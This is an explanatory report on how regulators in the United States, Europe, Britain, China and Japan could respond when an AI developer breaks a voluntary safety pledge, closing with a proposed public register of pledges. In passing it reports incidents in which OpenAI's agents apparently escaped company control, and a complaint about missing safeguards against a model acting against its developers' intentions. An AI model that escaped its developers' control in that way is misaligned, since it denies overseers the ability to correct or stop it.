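Section 5 of the FTC Act bans "unfair or deceptive acts or practices". Under a 1983 FTC policy, a company deceives consumers if it says, omits or does something likely to mislead a consumer acting reasonably. The claim must also be material, meaning it is likely to affect what people buy or how they use it. The FTC does not have to prove that the company meant to deceive anyone.

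In the example, the FTC could probably show that the promise was misleading. If the promise stays on the company's website after the release, new customers read that the company publishes its results with every model, which is no longer true. The FTC can compare the website with the company's conduct on that day, so unlike the investors in the Shanghai share-purchase case, it doesn't have to show that the promise was insincere from the start. Its case would be weaker if an executive had made the promise only once, in a speech that few customers heard.

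The law firm Kelley Drye argued for this use of Section 5 in *Those AI Commitments from the Tech Companies Aren't Just Voluntary* (2023), soon after the first companies made their commitments to the White House. The firm wrote that the FTC can act on a broken promise whether the company made it in a privacy policy, a blog post or a public forum. The FTC has brought many cases against companies that falsely claimed to follow Safe Harbor and Privacy Shield, two voluntary programmes for moving Europeans' personal data to the United States.

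Vague wording may protect a company less than its lawyers hope, because the FTC considers the overall impression a statement makes on an ordinary person. The law firm Kelley Drye thought some of the White House commitments were specific enough to enforce immediately, including promises to test models and report publicly on their abilities and limits.

The privacy cases are an imperfect precedent for AI safety pledges. A company either belongs to a privacy programme or does not, and the programme protects the customer's own data. An AI safety pledge may protect strangers from an attack by one of the company's customers. Most of the FTC's privacy cases also ended in settlements, as Kelley Drye acknowledges, so judges have had few chances to rule on how broadly the argument applies.

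### Do customers care about safety tests?

The FTC would probably find it hardest to show that the promise was material. Under its 1983 policy, the FTC presumes that a company's express claims are material, as are claims that significantly involve health or safety. But the company can rebut this presumption with evidence, such as evidence that customers kept signing up after the press reported the missing results. It could also argue that people who use a chatbot to write emails choose it for its price and quality, not because the developer has checked whether it can help someone build a biological weapon.

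Armour and colleagues found the same limit when British firms harmed outsiders. The FTC would have an easier case if a company broke a pledge to test for dangers to its own users, such as whether a chatbot encourages self-harm.

A company's own marketing could also help the FTC, since a developer that advertises its model as the safe choice evidently expects safety to attract customers. Evidence that businesses asked for test results before signing a contract would be even better, because those businesses acted on the information.

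Even if the FTC won, the public might never see the test results. Section 5 bans deception but does not ban releasing an untested model, so a company can usually comply in future by withdrawing its promise. The FTC generally cannot fine a company for a first violation of Section 5. It usually obtains an order, often through a settlement and often for 20 years, and can then seek more than $50,000 for each breach of the order. If the order required the company to publish its test results, its voluntary pledge to do so would become legally binding.

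### Warning letters and demands for information

The FTC can start with a warning letter that asks a company to correct its claims. In 2020 it sent hundreds of these letters to sellers of supposed Covid-19 treatments, and it said nearly all recipients quickly corrected their claims. Those sellers only had to change their advertising, though. An AI developer that received a letter about missing safety tests might publish them, or might just delete the promise.

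The FTC can send a company a civil investigative demand, a kind of subpoena, for documents or testimony. Section 6(b) of the FTC Act also lets it study an industry without suspecting any particular company. The National Law Review's *FTC Launches Personalized Pricing and Compensation 6(b) Study* (2026) describes orders that the FTC sent to nine companies in October about their use of personal data to set prices and pay. The companies must answer within 45 days.

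The FTC could use the same power to ask every large AI developer to list its safety pledges and explain what it has done about each one. It would not need to decide first whether anyone had broken the law. The answers would fill many of the gaps that Wang and colleagues found in the companies' public documents.

### The proposed statement of July 2026

On 1 July 2026 the FTC proposed a policy statement on how Section 5 applies to AI systems that give deliberately slanted answers. According to Inside Privacy (2026), a blog by the law firm Covington, the FTC reasons that AI companies have led people to expect accurate and objective answers, partly through their marketing. A company may therefore be deceiving its users if it secretly designs a model to pursue some other aim, such as promoting an ideology. Mistakes that result from the limits of the technology generally don't count as deception.

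The proposal's reasoning could support a case over a broken safety pledge, although it does not deal with such pledges. If general marketing can imply a promise of objectivity, an express promise to publish test results should be a firmer basis for enforcement. The proposal also suggests that a company can reduce its liability with a clear and prominent notice, but not with a line buried in the terms of service. A developer could therefore announce openly that it sometimes releases models before publishing the test results.

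The FTC would have difficulty applying this theory fairly. People disagree about which answers are objective, and punishing companies for slanted answers could exceed the First Amendment limits on official pressure. Safety training also changes a model's answers on purpose, for example by making it refuse to explain how to build a bomb. The FTC would need to distinguish such training from the steering it considers deceptive, or accept that a prominent notice is enough.

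The FTC also suggests that its interpretation could override state laws that make companies alter their models' answers. It names Colorado's AI law, which can make developers liable for discrimination resulting from their customers' use of AI. SB 53 would be harder to override because it requires developers to publish and follow safety plans and does not regulate what their models say. Inside Privacy predicts more disputes between state AI laws and federal policy. The FTC accepted comments on its proposal until 31 July and is not known to have adopted a final version.

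### The investigation of AI companies

The FTC is now investigating the AI industry over safety incidents, not broken pledges. An official confirmed the investigation on 30 September 2026, one day after the companies signed the voluntary accord at the White House (Ruberry, 2026, *US watchdog to investigate AI labs for potential consumer harms*). The investigation began earlier in the year and covers OpenAI, Anthropic and METR, which both companies used to analyse incidents, according to *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR* (Capelouto and Gold, 2026).

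On 14 October the FTC sent OpenAI and Anthropic demands of more than 50 pages each. Curi (2026), in *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*, reports that the demands cover security incidents, safeguards, privacy policies and marketing materials. The request for marketing materials suggests that the FTC may compare what the companies told customers with what they did. It would have to make the same comparison in a case about a broken pledge.

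The FTC then demanded on 26 October that Anthropic executives testify (Curi, 2026, *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*). This resembles a Chinese supervisory interview, but it is part of an investigation that could end in a lawsuit. People at other AI companies received similar demands, according to Infobae's *Directivos de Anthropic van a declarar en investigación sobre la seguridad* (2026). By 4 November the FTC had announced no legal action against Anthropic or OpenAI and no date for the testimony.

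The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, told Reuters in September that companies must answer for the harm their chatbots cause. He said records of the incidents showed the systems following instructions, not acting on their own. If the FTC keeps this view, a company will find it hard to blame a broken promise on its model's unexpected behaviour.

The investigation could already affect Anthropic even though the FTC has not accused it of anything. Anthropic told investors that it might face significant costs and have to change the design of its models, according to Infobae. Its shares still rose by more than 34% on their first day of trading less than a month later, although the offering price may already have reflected the risk.

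### When a safety statement matters to investors

Investors and the SEC can act against a company only if it misleads investors about something material. The Supreme Court considers a fact material if a reasonable investor would probably find it important. For an uncertain event, such as an accident, courts consider how likely it is and how large its effect would be.

A single missing test report might not be material to investors. As a rough illustration, a 1% chance of a disaster that costs the company $100 billion is an expected loss of $1 billion, which is less than 0.1% of the value of a $1.5 trillion company. The omission would matter more if it concealed evidence that a disaster was much more likely than investors thought.

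Courts also dismiss lawsuits over vaguely optimistic statements, which American lawyers call puffery. In *Singh v. Cigna* (2019), investors sued a health insurer that had described its commitment to following regulations. A federal appeals court held that a reasonable investor would not rely on such generic statements. An AI company that says only that it "takes safety seriously" would have a similar defence.

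More specific claims have led to liability. After an explosion killed 29 miners at a Massey Energy coal mine in 2010, investors argued that the company had misled them about its safety record. A federal court let the case proceed, partly because Massey had repeatedly emphasised safety and published accident rates. The SEC sued the mining company Vale in 2022, after the collapse of one of its dams in Brazil killed 270 people. The SEC alleged that Vale had assured investors its dams were stable while manipulating safety audits. Vale settled for $55.9 million.

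Although most victims of both disasters were not investors, the companies' safety statements could still be material because disasters also cost shareholders money. This gives securities law an advantage over consumer law for pledges that protect the public. But both cases followed many deaths, and before any accident it would be much harder to show that investors cared about missing test results.

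In the example, the promise to publish results with every release is specific enough to check. If the company repeated it in a report to investors after failing to publish, the report would be false. If the company made the promise honestly and broke it later, investors would struggle to show that they had been deceived when it was made. Investors who sue under the SEC's main anti-fraud rule must also prove that the company knew its statement was misleading or was reckless about it, but the SEC can bring some charges by proving only negligence.

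### The SEC's comment letters

The SEC's staff review companies' filings and send comment letters asking for clarifications or corrections. In the example, they could ask the company whether it published test results for its latest model and, if not, why it still tells investors that it publishes them. A comment letter is similar to the question letters that Chinese companies receive from stock exchanges, and is not a finding that the company broke the law.

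A company has a strong reason to cooperate with SEC staff before it lists, because it cannot sell its shares to the public until the SEC declares its registration statement effective. After it lists, the staff must review its filings at least once every three years, but its shares can keep trading while it disputes a staff comment.

The SEC publishes the letters and replies at least 20 business days after the review ends. Its letters to Anthropic, if any, could therefore appear from about mid-December 2026. They would show whether the staff asked about the company's safety commitments.

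### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic sent the SEC a confidential draft of its registration statement in June 2026 and then said it could go public once the SEC finished its review. It made the filing public on 26 October and listed on the Nasdaq on 19 November, raising $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). OpenAI has not listed, but The National's *Anthropic IPO is largest in history, overtaking SpaceX* (2026) reports that many expect it to list in 2027. Google's parent company has been listed for years, and SpaceX, which owns xAI, listed in June.

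Companies must be honest with investors whether or not they are listed. In 2018 the SEC sued Theranos, an unlisted blood-testing company, for deceiving private investors. But a listed company must also publish regular reports, which the SEC can check against its conduct, and has many more shareholders who can sue. Anyone who bought shares in Anthropic's offering can also sue the company over a material false statement in the registration statement without proving intent to deceive.

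Anthropic warned these investors about many risks. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports that nearly a third of the 335-page filing was about risks, including "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". According to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*, Anthropic said that it makes judgement calls about whether a model is safe enough to release and cannot guarantee that its safeguards will be adequate. The New Republic's *Anthropic's Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects* (2026) reports that Anthropic also warned it might discover some of a model's abilities only after releasing it. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, adds that Anthropic expects it may become less able to measure whether its models behave as intended.

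Warnings like these would make it hard for investors to claim that Anthropic had promised them safe models. But a company can't describe a risk as possible if it has already happened. In 2021 a federal appeals court let investors sue Google's parent company for reporting no significant change in its risks after it discovered a flaw that exposed users' private data. If Anthropic had already skipped a promised test, a warning that it "might" fail to test a model would not protect it.

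Anthropic acknowledged that failing to manage AI safety risks could harm its brand, business and finances, according to NDTV Profit. That acknowledgment would help the SEC argue that a specific false statement about safety was material.

Anthropic's filing and its public statements don't fully match. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) concludes that Anthropic will host outside evaluators on its own but will slow development only if the whole industry does. On the day of the listing, however, Dario Amodei promised that Anthropic would pace the training and release of its systems, "taking as long as is necessary to have confidence that they are safe". His promise, as quoted in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*, included no condition about competitors.

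Amodei's promise would be hard to enforce because it has no deadline and lets Anthropic decide when it is confident. A court might well consider it puffery. The SEC would have a better case if Anthropic's records showed that it had released a model its safety staff considered unsafe.

A more basic limit of securities law is that shareholders may have no loss to recover if the company makes money by breaking its promise and releasing a model before its tests are ready. In *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*, Chakravorti (2026) criticises the filing for saying little about risks to everyone else and argues that AI needs a second prospectus.

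### California's SB 53

SB 53 avoids most of these problems because California's attorney general does not have to show that anyone was misled. It applies to developers of frontier models, defined as those trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Its strictest duties apply to large frontier developers, defined as those with annual revenue above $500 million.

A large developer must publish and follow a framework that explains how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks. If it makes a material change to the framework, it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The law also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks or how the developer manages them, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. The attorney general can sue for up to $1 million per violation.

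The company in the example would probably violate SB 53 by not publishing its test results, even if it had never promised to publish them. The law requires a large developer to publish a report summarising its assessments of catastrophic risk and their results before or when it releases a new frontier model. The attorney general would only have to show that the law covers the company and the model, and that the company released the model without the report.

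The company might reply that the release was experimental, as Google did over Gemini 2.5 Pro in 2025, before SB 53 took effect. The law does not count a model as deployed if the developer shares it mainly to develop or evaluate it. That exception fits sharing a model with a small group of testers, but it would be hard to apply to a model that anyone can use.

SB 53 covers only catastrophic risks, such as a model helping to cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries in a single incident. A company that promised to publish tests of how its chatbot treats children could break that promise without violating the law. Companies can also leave details out of what they publish to protect trade secrets, security or public safety.

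Developers may also make some promises outside the framework that the law makes binding. Anthropic calls its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) voluntary in the introduction. Its web page on voluntary commitments (Anthropic, 2026, updated in July) mentions a separate Frontier Compliance Framework, which the company wrote to comply with the law. Breaking a promise that appears only in the voluntary policy would therefore not automatically violate SB 53, although the ban on misleading statements could still apply.

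The Midas Project made the first prominent complaint under the law in February 2026. It alleged that OpenAI had broken its own framework by releasing a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, without the required safeguards against the model acting contrary to its developers' intentions. OpenAI had treated the model as highly capable at cyberattacks, which the group said triggered the requirement. OpenAI replied that the safeguards were required only if the model could also act independently over long periods. It said its framework was ambiguous on this point and that it had complied with the law.

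The dispute shows a weakness in making companies follow rules they write themselves, which is that a precise framework exposes a developer to more legal risk than a vague one. British bidders similarly take on more risk by giving undertakings. The attorney general is not known to have acted on the complaint. California's lawsuit against OpenAI in November arose from later incidents.

SB 53 does not require the attorney general to warn a company before suing, but he can ask it to correct its conduct first. The maximum fine for one violation, $1 million, is tiny for the largest companies. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic had revenue of $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, which is about $1 million every eight minutes. A public finding by the attorney general might cost such a company more than the fine by helping investors or the FTC build their own cases.

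### New York's RAISE Act

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and follows California's approach closely. Large developers will have to publish and follow a safety framework and report serious safety incidents to the state within 72 hours. The attorney general will be able to seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

New York's law differs from California's mainly in creating an office within the state's Department of Financial Services, which already supervises banks and insurers. The office will oversee developers and report on AI risks. In the example, its staff could ask the company about the missing results before the attorney general decided whether to sue. California's law lacks this informal first step. The higher fine for repeated violations would give companies more reason to answer the office's questions.

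### Other state powers

State attorneys general can also use their general consumer protection laws, which Kelley Drye describes as virtually identical to the FTC's power over deception. They face the same difficulty showing that consumers care about a safety pledge, but many states can fine a company for a first violation. In California the maximum is $2,500 per violation, so the total could be large if a court counted each misled customer as a separate violation.

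Many of these laws also let an attorney general accept a company's written assurance that it will stop the conduct, rather than sue. In the example, the company could agree to publish the missing results and report on its next few releases. Breaking such an assurance can make a later lawsuit easier to win.

Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI under consumer protection laws on 14 October 2026, according to Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures*. They allege that it misled users, including children, about the safety of its chatbot. The case could help establish what counts as a misleading safety claim, but it concerns harm to users, so it may not settle whether people rely on pledges that protect non-users.

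### The agreements with OpenAI

The attorneys general of Delaware and California have separate leverage over OpenAI because it began as a nonprofit, is incorporated in Delaware and is based in California. In October 2025, both agreed not to object to OpenAI's plan to restructure its business, in return for commitments about safety and control.

Under these agreements, the nonprofit keeps control of the business, and its safety committee can stop a model's release. On safety and security questions, the directors of the business must consider OpenAI's mission and not shareholders' financial interests. OpenAI must give the attorneys general advance notice of major changes to its governance.

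OpenAI made binding commitments because it wanted official support, as SoftBank did when it bought ARM. Unlike most AI safety pledges, OpenAI's commitments are owed to particular officials who have a reason to check them.

The agreements would be less useful in the example because they do not require OpenAI to publish test results with each model. The attorneys general could still ask whether the safety committee had seen the results and why it had allowed the release. If the committee had not reviewed the model, they could question whether OpenAI was giving it the authority it had promised. The attorneys general would have much less influence over other AI companies, because most of those companies never had nonprofit assets for them to protect.

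## What can authorities in Europe and Asia do about a broken AI safety pledge?

Officials in the European Union, Britain, China and Japan can rarely punish an AI developer just for breaking a safety pledge. The European Commission comes closest, because it can make some promises legally binding if a developer offers them during talks with officials. Japan's government can question a company without showing that it broke any law, but it can't yet make the company answer.

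The table returns to the developer that promised to publish its safety test results with every new model and then released one without them.

| | Is the broken promise enough? | What officials could do in the example |
|---|---|---|
| European Union | Only if the Commission has made the promise binding, or if the promise misled consumers | Demand the test results, examine the model, and fine the developer if it has broken the AI Act |
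| United Kingdom | Only if the promise misled consumers | Ask the developer to explain |
| China | Probably not | Summon the developer's managers if the release also broke a rule or created a security risk |
| Japan | Enough for questions and advice, but not for a penalty | Ask for an explanation and advise the developer to publish the results |

### The steps before a fine under the EU's AI Act

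The AI Act sets rules for developers of general-purpose models, which can handle many kinds of task. All of these developers must document their models and publish a summary of the training data. Developers of models with "systemic risk" must also test them, reduce the risk of large-scale harm and report serious incidents. The Act presumes systemic risk in any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The Commission's AI Office began enforcing the rules for general-purpose models on 2 August 2026, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026).

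Under Article 91 of the EU AI Act, the AI Office can start a structured dialogue with the developer before formally requesting information. This is the EU's nearest equivalent to a supervisory interview, but it is not a reprimand, and the Act doesn't require officials to publish anything about it.

A formal request must state its legal basis and purpose, list the information required and set a deadline. If the answers are insufficient, the AI Office can evaluate the model under Article 92, and the developer must give it access.

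Under *Article 93*, the European Commission can then request that a developer comply with certain duties, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. However, it can request new safeguards against a systemic risk only if its own evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern". A company's failure to add promised safeguards would not meet that test.

Article 101 sets the maximum fine at €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The Commission can fine a developer for breaking the rules, giving misleading information or ignoring a requested measure, so refusing to cooperate can make a small dispute expensive. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the developer its preliminary findings and consider the reply.

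In the example, the AI Office could ask for the missing results to check that the developer had tested its model. The developer could satisfy the AI Office by handing them over and still break its promise to make them public.

### When the Commission can make a promise binding

Under Article 93, the Commission can also turn a voluntary promise into a legal duty. Suppose the AI Office has evidence that a model could help people attack computer networks. During a structured dialogue, the developer might offer to limit access to that ability and let outside experts check the limits. The Commission could then make the offer binding by formal decision and declare that it had no further grounds for action.

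Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* compares this to a procedure in EU competition law, under which the Commission can fine a company for breaking a binding commitment without proving its original suspicion. In 2009 Microsoft committed to offering Windows users a choice of web browsers, but it then left the choice screen out of an update for more than a year. The Commission fined it €561 million in 2013, and had to show only that the screen was missing.

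The AI Act is less explicit about fines for broken commitments. Article 101 mentions developers that ignore a requested measure, but not those that break a commitment the Commission has made binding. The Commission could argue that making a commitment binding would be pointless if breaking it had no consequences, but a developer could contest this in court.

The procedure also depends on the developer making an offer, so the Commission cannot make an old pledge from a company's blog binding on its own. The offer must address a systemic risk at EU level, so a promise to publish test results would qualify only if publication helped to reduce such a risk.

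Developers will probably offer commitments when they fear something worse, such as a recall. As far as is known, the Commission has not yet made any AI developer's commitments binding.

### What signing the code of practice means

Many developers have made promises under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which independent experts drafted and the EU published on 10 July 2025. Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) describes the code as a voluntary way for companies to show that they meet their legal duties, which apply whether or not they sign. The signatories include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign.

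The other two chapters, on transparency and copyright, apply to general-purpose models more widely. The safety chapter is for developers of models with systemic risk. It commits them to write a safety framework, follow it and send the AI Office a report on each new model. The report has to describe the developer's tests and explain why the developer considers the remaining risk acceptable. Signatories also agree to deadlines for reporting serious incidents.

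The public may see little of this, because signatories agree to publish summaries of their frameworks and model reports only where doing so is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk.

A company can depart from the code without breaking the AI Act, but it must then show that its alternative way of meeting its duties is adequate. The Commission has said that it will focus on whether signatories follow the code, and that companies that haven't signed may receive more requests for information. Article 101 requires the Commission to take commitments under the code into account when it sets a fine.

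Under the EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, a company can mislead consumers by saying in its marketing that it is bound by a code of conduct and then breaking a commitment in that code. The commitment must be firm and verifiable, and the breach must be likely to affect a consumer's decision. A national authority would therefore have to show that customers care about safety tests, as the FTC would. No authority is known to have used this rule over an AI safety pledge.

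### How the Commission has used its powers

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information within a month of gaining its enforcement powers. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August.

Mondaq describes two sets of requests from the Commission. In one, the Commission asked developers how they secured their models, used outside evaluators and monitored models after release. It did not name them, although some reportedly develop the world's most advanced models. The other set went to more than 30 companies that had neither published summaries of their training data nor taken part in informal talks about compliance.

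This second set suggests that a company can sometimes avoid a formal request by talking to officials early. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents developers, says the approach before August was "very cooperative". He says the AI Office now expects developers to have their documents ready and to have signed the code or complied with its three chapters another way.

The requests were titled "Simple request for information". According to Mondaq, for some AI systems a company does not have to answer a simple request, but the Commission can fine it for a misleading answer. If the same is true for models, the AI Office began with the milder of its two kinds of formal request.

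The Commission soon added public criticism. At a press briefing on 11 September, a journalist asked about incidents in which OpenAI's agents had escaped the company's control. Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier replied that developers should "get their house in order" and that the Commission could even recall models. Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, considers it new for the Commission to publicly mention a recall in connection with specific incidents.

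Regnier's warning might worry investors or business customers, but it did not follow a formal finding against OpenAI, so a company that objected would have had no decision to appeal.

The Commission is also relying less on what developers choose to tell it. etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) reports that the Commission is building secure environments to test the most advanced models itself. According to Mätzler, the AI Office has opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers. An employee who knows that a company skipped its promised tests could report it there, but the AI Office would still need to connect the failure to a legal duty.

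By 11 October the Commission was reviewing replies from more than 30 companies, including some from China. According to Arab48, the requests do not mean any of the companies broke the law. The Commission is not known to have fined a developer or withdrawn a model under these powers by early December.

### Britain's voluntary arrangements

No British law specifically requires an AI developer to keep a safety pledge it made to the government. Britain and South Korea secured the Seoul commitments in 2024, but neither gained legal power to enforce them. When 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking those commitments, they could only ask the company to improve.

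The UK government's AI Security Institute tests advanced models with the developers' agreement. It has no statutory power to demand access, order a change or delay a release. The government also signed memoranda of understanding with Anthropic and OpenAI in 2025, but neither is legally binding. If a company stopped cooperating, officials could criticise it publicly or end the partnership.

Britain has stronger powers over claims that mislead consumers. Since April 2025 its consumer regulator, the Competition and Markets Authority, has been able to fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide turnover without going to court first. Like the FTC, the regulator must normally show that the claim was likely to affect a consumer's decision, which would be hard if the developer had made its promise only to ministers.

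Other regulators can act if an AI product breaks the laws they enforce. In January 2026 Britain was investigating Grok, xAI's chatbot, over sexualised images of real people, according to The News International's *Japan launches probe into 'Grok AI' following global scrutiny over 'inappropriate' content* (2026). Ofcom, the communications regulator, opened the case under the Online Safety Act, which covers illegal and harmful content online and does not require Ofcom to find that anyone broke a promise.

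A developer that wants to reassure the British government about its models cannot give it binding undertakings like those that bidders can give the Takeover Panel.

### China's regulatory talks

China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), often summons companies to meetings called *yuetan* (约谈), literally "talks by appointment". They are separate from the securities regulator's supervisory interviews.

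The CAC's 2015 rules for these talks let officials summon the managers of internet news services over serious violations, such as failing to deal with illegal content promptly. Officials would point out the problem and demand a correction. A company that did not comply could receive a warning or a fine, have to suspend its service, or lose its licence. Repeated summonses could also lead to heavier punishment.

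The Cybersecurity Law, in force since 2017, extended talks to other companies that run networks. Officials can summon the person in charge after a security incident or if they find a substantial security risk, so they do not always need to identify a breach of law. In the example, they could perhaps treat the release of an untested model as a security risk. That argument would be much weaker if the developer had tested the model and only failed to publish the results.

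Recent cases involving AI mostly concern content. On 28 April 2026 the CAC announced that the video editor Jianying (known abroad as CapCut), the chatbot app Maoxiang, and the image and video generator Jimeng AI had failed to label AI-generated material properly. According to etnet's *【ＡＩ】內地網信部門查處多款字節AI產品，涉未落實生成合成內容標識要求*, the CAC directed local officials to summon the operators, order corrections, issue warnings and deal strictly with the people responsible.

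The CAC named the products, the rules they had broken and the measures it had taken, but did not identify the managers or publish their explanation. etnet used public information to identify ByteDance, the creator of TikTok, as the owner of all three products.

The ByteDance case went beyond an informal sanction, because Chinese law classes a formal warning (*jinggao*) from an agency as an administrative penalty, unlike the warning letters that the CSRC sends to promisors. 聯合新聞網's *中整頓AI生成亂象 剪映、貓箱、即夢AI涉違規遭約談* cites a commentary by the business news outlet Yicai that called the case the first time officials had publicly named and punished companies under the labelling rules.

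Two days later the CAC announced a four-month campaign against the misuse of AI. HK01's *網信辦開展為期4個月專項行動 重點整治AI應用亂象 嚴打假信息* lists the campaign's first targets, including models that companies had not registered with the authorities, weak safety filters and poor security for open-source models.

By early July, Chinese officials had acted against more than 14,000 AI products, including websites, apps and agents. Yicai's *中央网信办深入开展"清朗·整治AI应用乱象"专项行动第一阶段工作* (2026) mentions that officials in Guangdong combined talks with technical inspections and site visits. In the second phase of the campaign, officials acted against about 2,400 more websites and apps, according to Yicai's *中央网信办深入开展"清朗·整治AI应用乱象"专项行动第二阶段工作* (2026).

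These totals show that the CAC can act on a large scale, but not whether its talks with companies work. They do not include how many companies officials summoned or how many later broke the rules again. Officials also removed products and closed accounts, so any improvement could have come from those harsher measures.

The CAC also publicised companies' improvements. In its July account, for example, it credited DeepSeek with adding checks for malicious training data. Companies may value this praise, especially if they depend on official goodwill, but readers have only the regulator's description of what changed.

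### The Chinese safety commitments of December 2024

In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, signed AI safety commitments organised by the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance. This industry body has close ties to a research institute under China's industry ministry, but it is not a regulator.

The companies promised to set up safety teams, test their models through methods such as red-teaming, and protect their data and infrastructure. They also promised to be more open about their models and to support safety research. Like many of the first White House commitments, most of these promises are too broad for an outsider to check.

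There is no known official sanction for breaking these commitments. The CAC could still summon a signatory if its conduct also broke a law. For example, if a company promised to test a model and then offered it to the public without the required registration, officials could act on the missing registration regardless of the promise.

This protects a Chinese developer less than it might seem to. The CAC enforces broad rules on content and security, so when it disapproves of a company's conduct, it may often find a related breach. The company may then fix what officials complained about without anyone establishing whether it kept its safety commitment.

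### Japan's law without penalties

Japan passed its AI Promotion Act in May 2025, mainly to encourage the development and use of AI. It took full effect on 1 September that year, according to the Cabinet Office's page on the Act.

Article 16 directs the government to gather information about AI and analyse cases in which AI has infringed people's rights. Officials can give companies guidance, advice and information, or take other necessary measures, as 日本時事新聞's *AI法見直しの骨子案、罰則は報告や命令に従わない場合に限る 海外事業者も対象* (2026) explains. They could probably publish their findings as a form of information, although Article 16 has no specific provision for naming a company.

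This wording suits a broken pledge better than wording that covers only violations of the law. Officials could ask the developer in the example why it withheld its test results, and advise it to publish them. But the Act does not penalize a company for failing to reply.

The dispute over Grok in January 2026 showed that this approach is fast but weak. Japan's Cabinet Office asked X, the social media platform where people were using Grok, to improve its safeguards. It also sent X written questions, according to The Straits Times' *Musk's Grok AI faces scrutiny from Japan over sexualised images*. On 16 January the minister for AI strategy, Kimi Onoda, publicly named the company and threatened legal action if nothing improved. X had not yet responded, The News International reports.

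xAI had announced new restrictions on Grok two days before Onoda spoke, but this is weak evidence that Japan's request worked. Several other governments were investigating Grok at the time, and Malaysia and Indonesia had blocked it. Onoda also said that people could still create the images. Japan is X's largest market outside the United States, so X may have cared more about its users there than about the Act.

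### Japan's plan to add penalties

In November 2026, a Japanese government working group acknowledged that some companies had not cooperated with investigations under Article 16. Its draft did not name them. On 27 November, officials outlined a bill to strengthen the government's powers over providers of advanced AI (Jiji Press, *Japan to Revise AI Law to Introduce Penalties*, 2026).

Japan's government would first recommend a correction. If the company ignored it without a good reason, the government could issue an order. Only a company that disobeyed an order or a request for a report would face a penalty, according to Infobae's *Japón prepara multas para las empresas de IA* (2026). The plan follows the logic of Ayres and Braithwaite's enforcement pyramid.

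Fines could reach 100 million yen (about $627,000), according to a report cited by Infobae, but the official outline gives no figure. As in California, the largest developers might care more about a published finding than about a fine of that size.

The bill would require providers of powerful AI services to prevent their systems from helping with cyberattacks or weapons of mass destruction, and to report serious harm. If a company broke a safety pledge about anything else, the government could still only question and advise it.

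Developers disagreed about how far the law should go. 日本時事新聞 reports that Anthropic's Japanese arm told the working group that voluntary efforts were not enough, and supported clear rules for the most advanced developers. Google warned against rigid regulation and asked Japan not to impose duties that apply before a service is released. The government plans to submit the bill to parliament in 2027.

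Japan is also preparing a voluntary code on AI and intellectual property, which covers matters such as the disclosure of training data. Jiji Press's *ＡＩ事業者は学習データ開示＝政府、知財保護へ基本指針案* (2026) describes a draft from August that is not legally binding. Under the draft, a company that accepts the code must announce this on its website and notify the government, then follow the code or explain why it has not.

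## How would a disclosure-based scheme for AI safety pledges work?

Under a disclosure-based scheme, AI developers would record their safety pledges in a public register, in a form that an official can check. If a developer broke a pledge, a small public office would question the developer, require a public explanation and issue a warning before asking another authority to seek a fine. No country is known to run such a scheme for AI, but most of its parts already exist in other laws or in published proposals.

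The scheme would need a short statute requiring developers to answer the office's questions about their registered pledges. Without one, a developer could ignore those questions, as companies in Japan can now. The statute would not require developers to make any pledges.

| Part | How it would work | Where the idea comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Public register | The office lists each pledge, its deadline and its status | Existing law: the FDA's list of promised drug studies. Proposals: registers of AI models |
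| Required form | Each pledge names a specific act, a date, the evidence that will prove it and the conditions for changing it | Existing rules: British takeover undertakings and Chinese rules on commitments. Proposal: the advice of Wang and colleagues |
| Advance notice of changes | The developer lists every change 30 days before it takes effect | Existing law: California requires reasons, but only afterwards. Proposal: a list of every change. Invented for illustration: the 30 days |
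| Question letter, interview, public explanation, warning | The office moves to the next step if the developer neither performs nor gives a good reason | Existing law: Chinese supervisory measures and the SEC's comment letters. Invented for illustration: the deadlines and the use for AI |
| Referral | After a final date, the office must send the case to an authority that can seek a fine | Existing law: the powers of the FTC and state attorneys general. Invented for illustration: the automatic referral |

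### The register and the form

Most published proposals would register AI models rather than companies' promises. *AI Model Registries* (2024) proposes that national governments keep a central database of the most advanced models, and that developers report safety information to it before releasing a model. A Carnegie Endowment proposal (2023) would also make it unlawful to use an unregistered model, which would give customers a reason to ask for proof of registration.

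*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) comes closest to proposing a register of pledges. It suggests giving the international AI summits a permanent secretariat that could follow up with companies on their summit safety commitments. For example, the secretariat could check whether a company releasing a model had shared its risk assessments and given outside assessors access.

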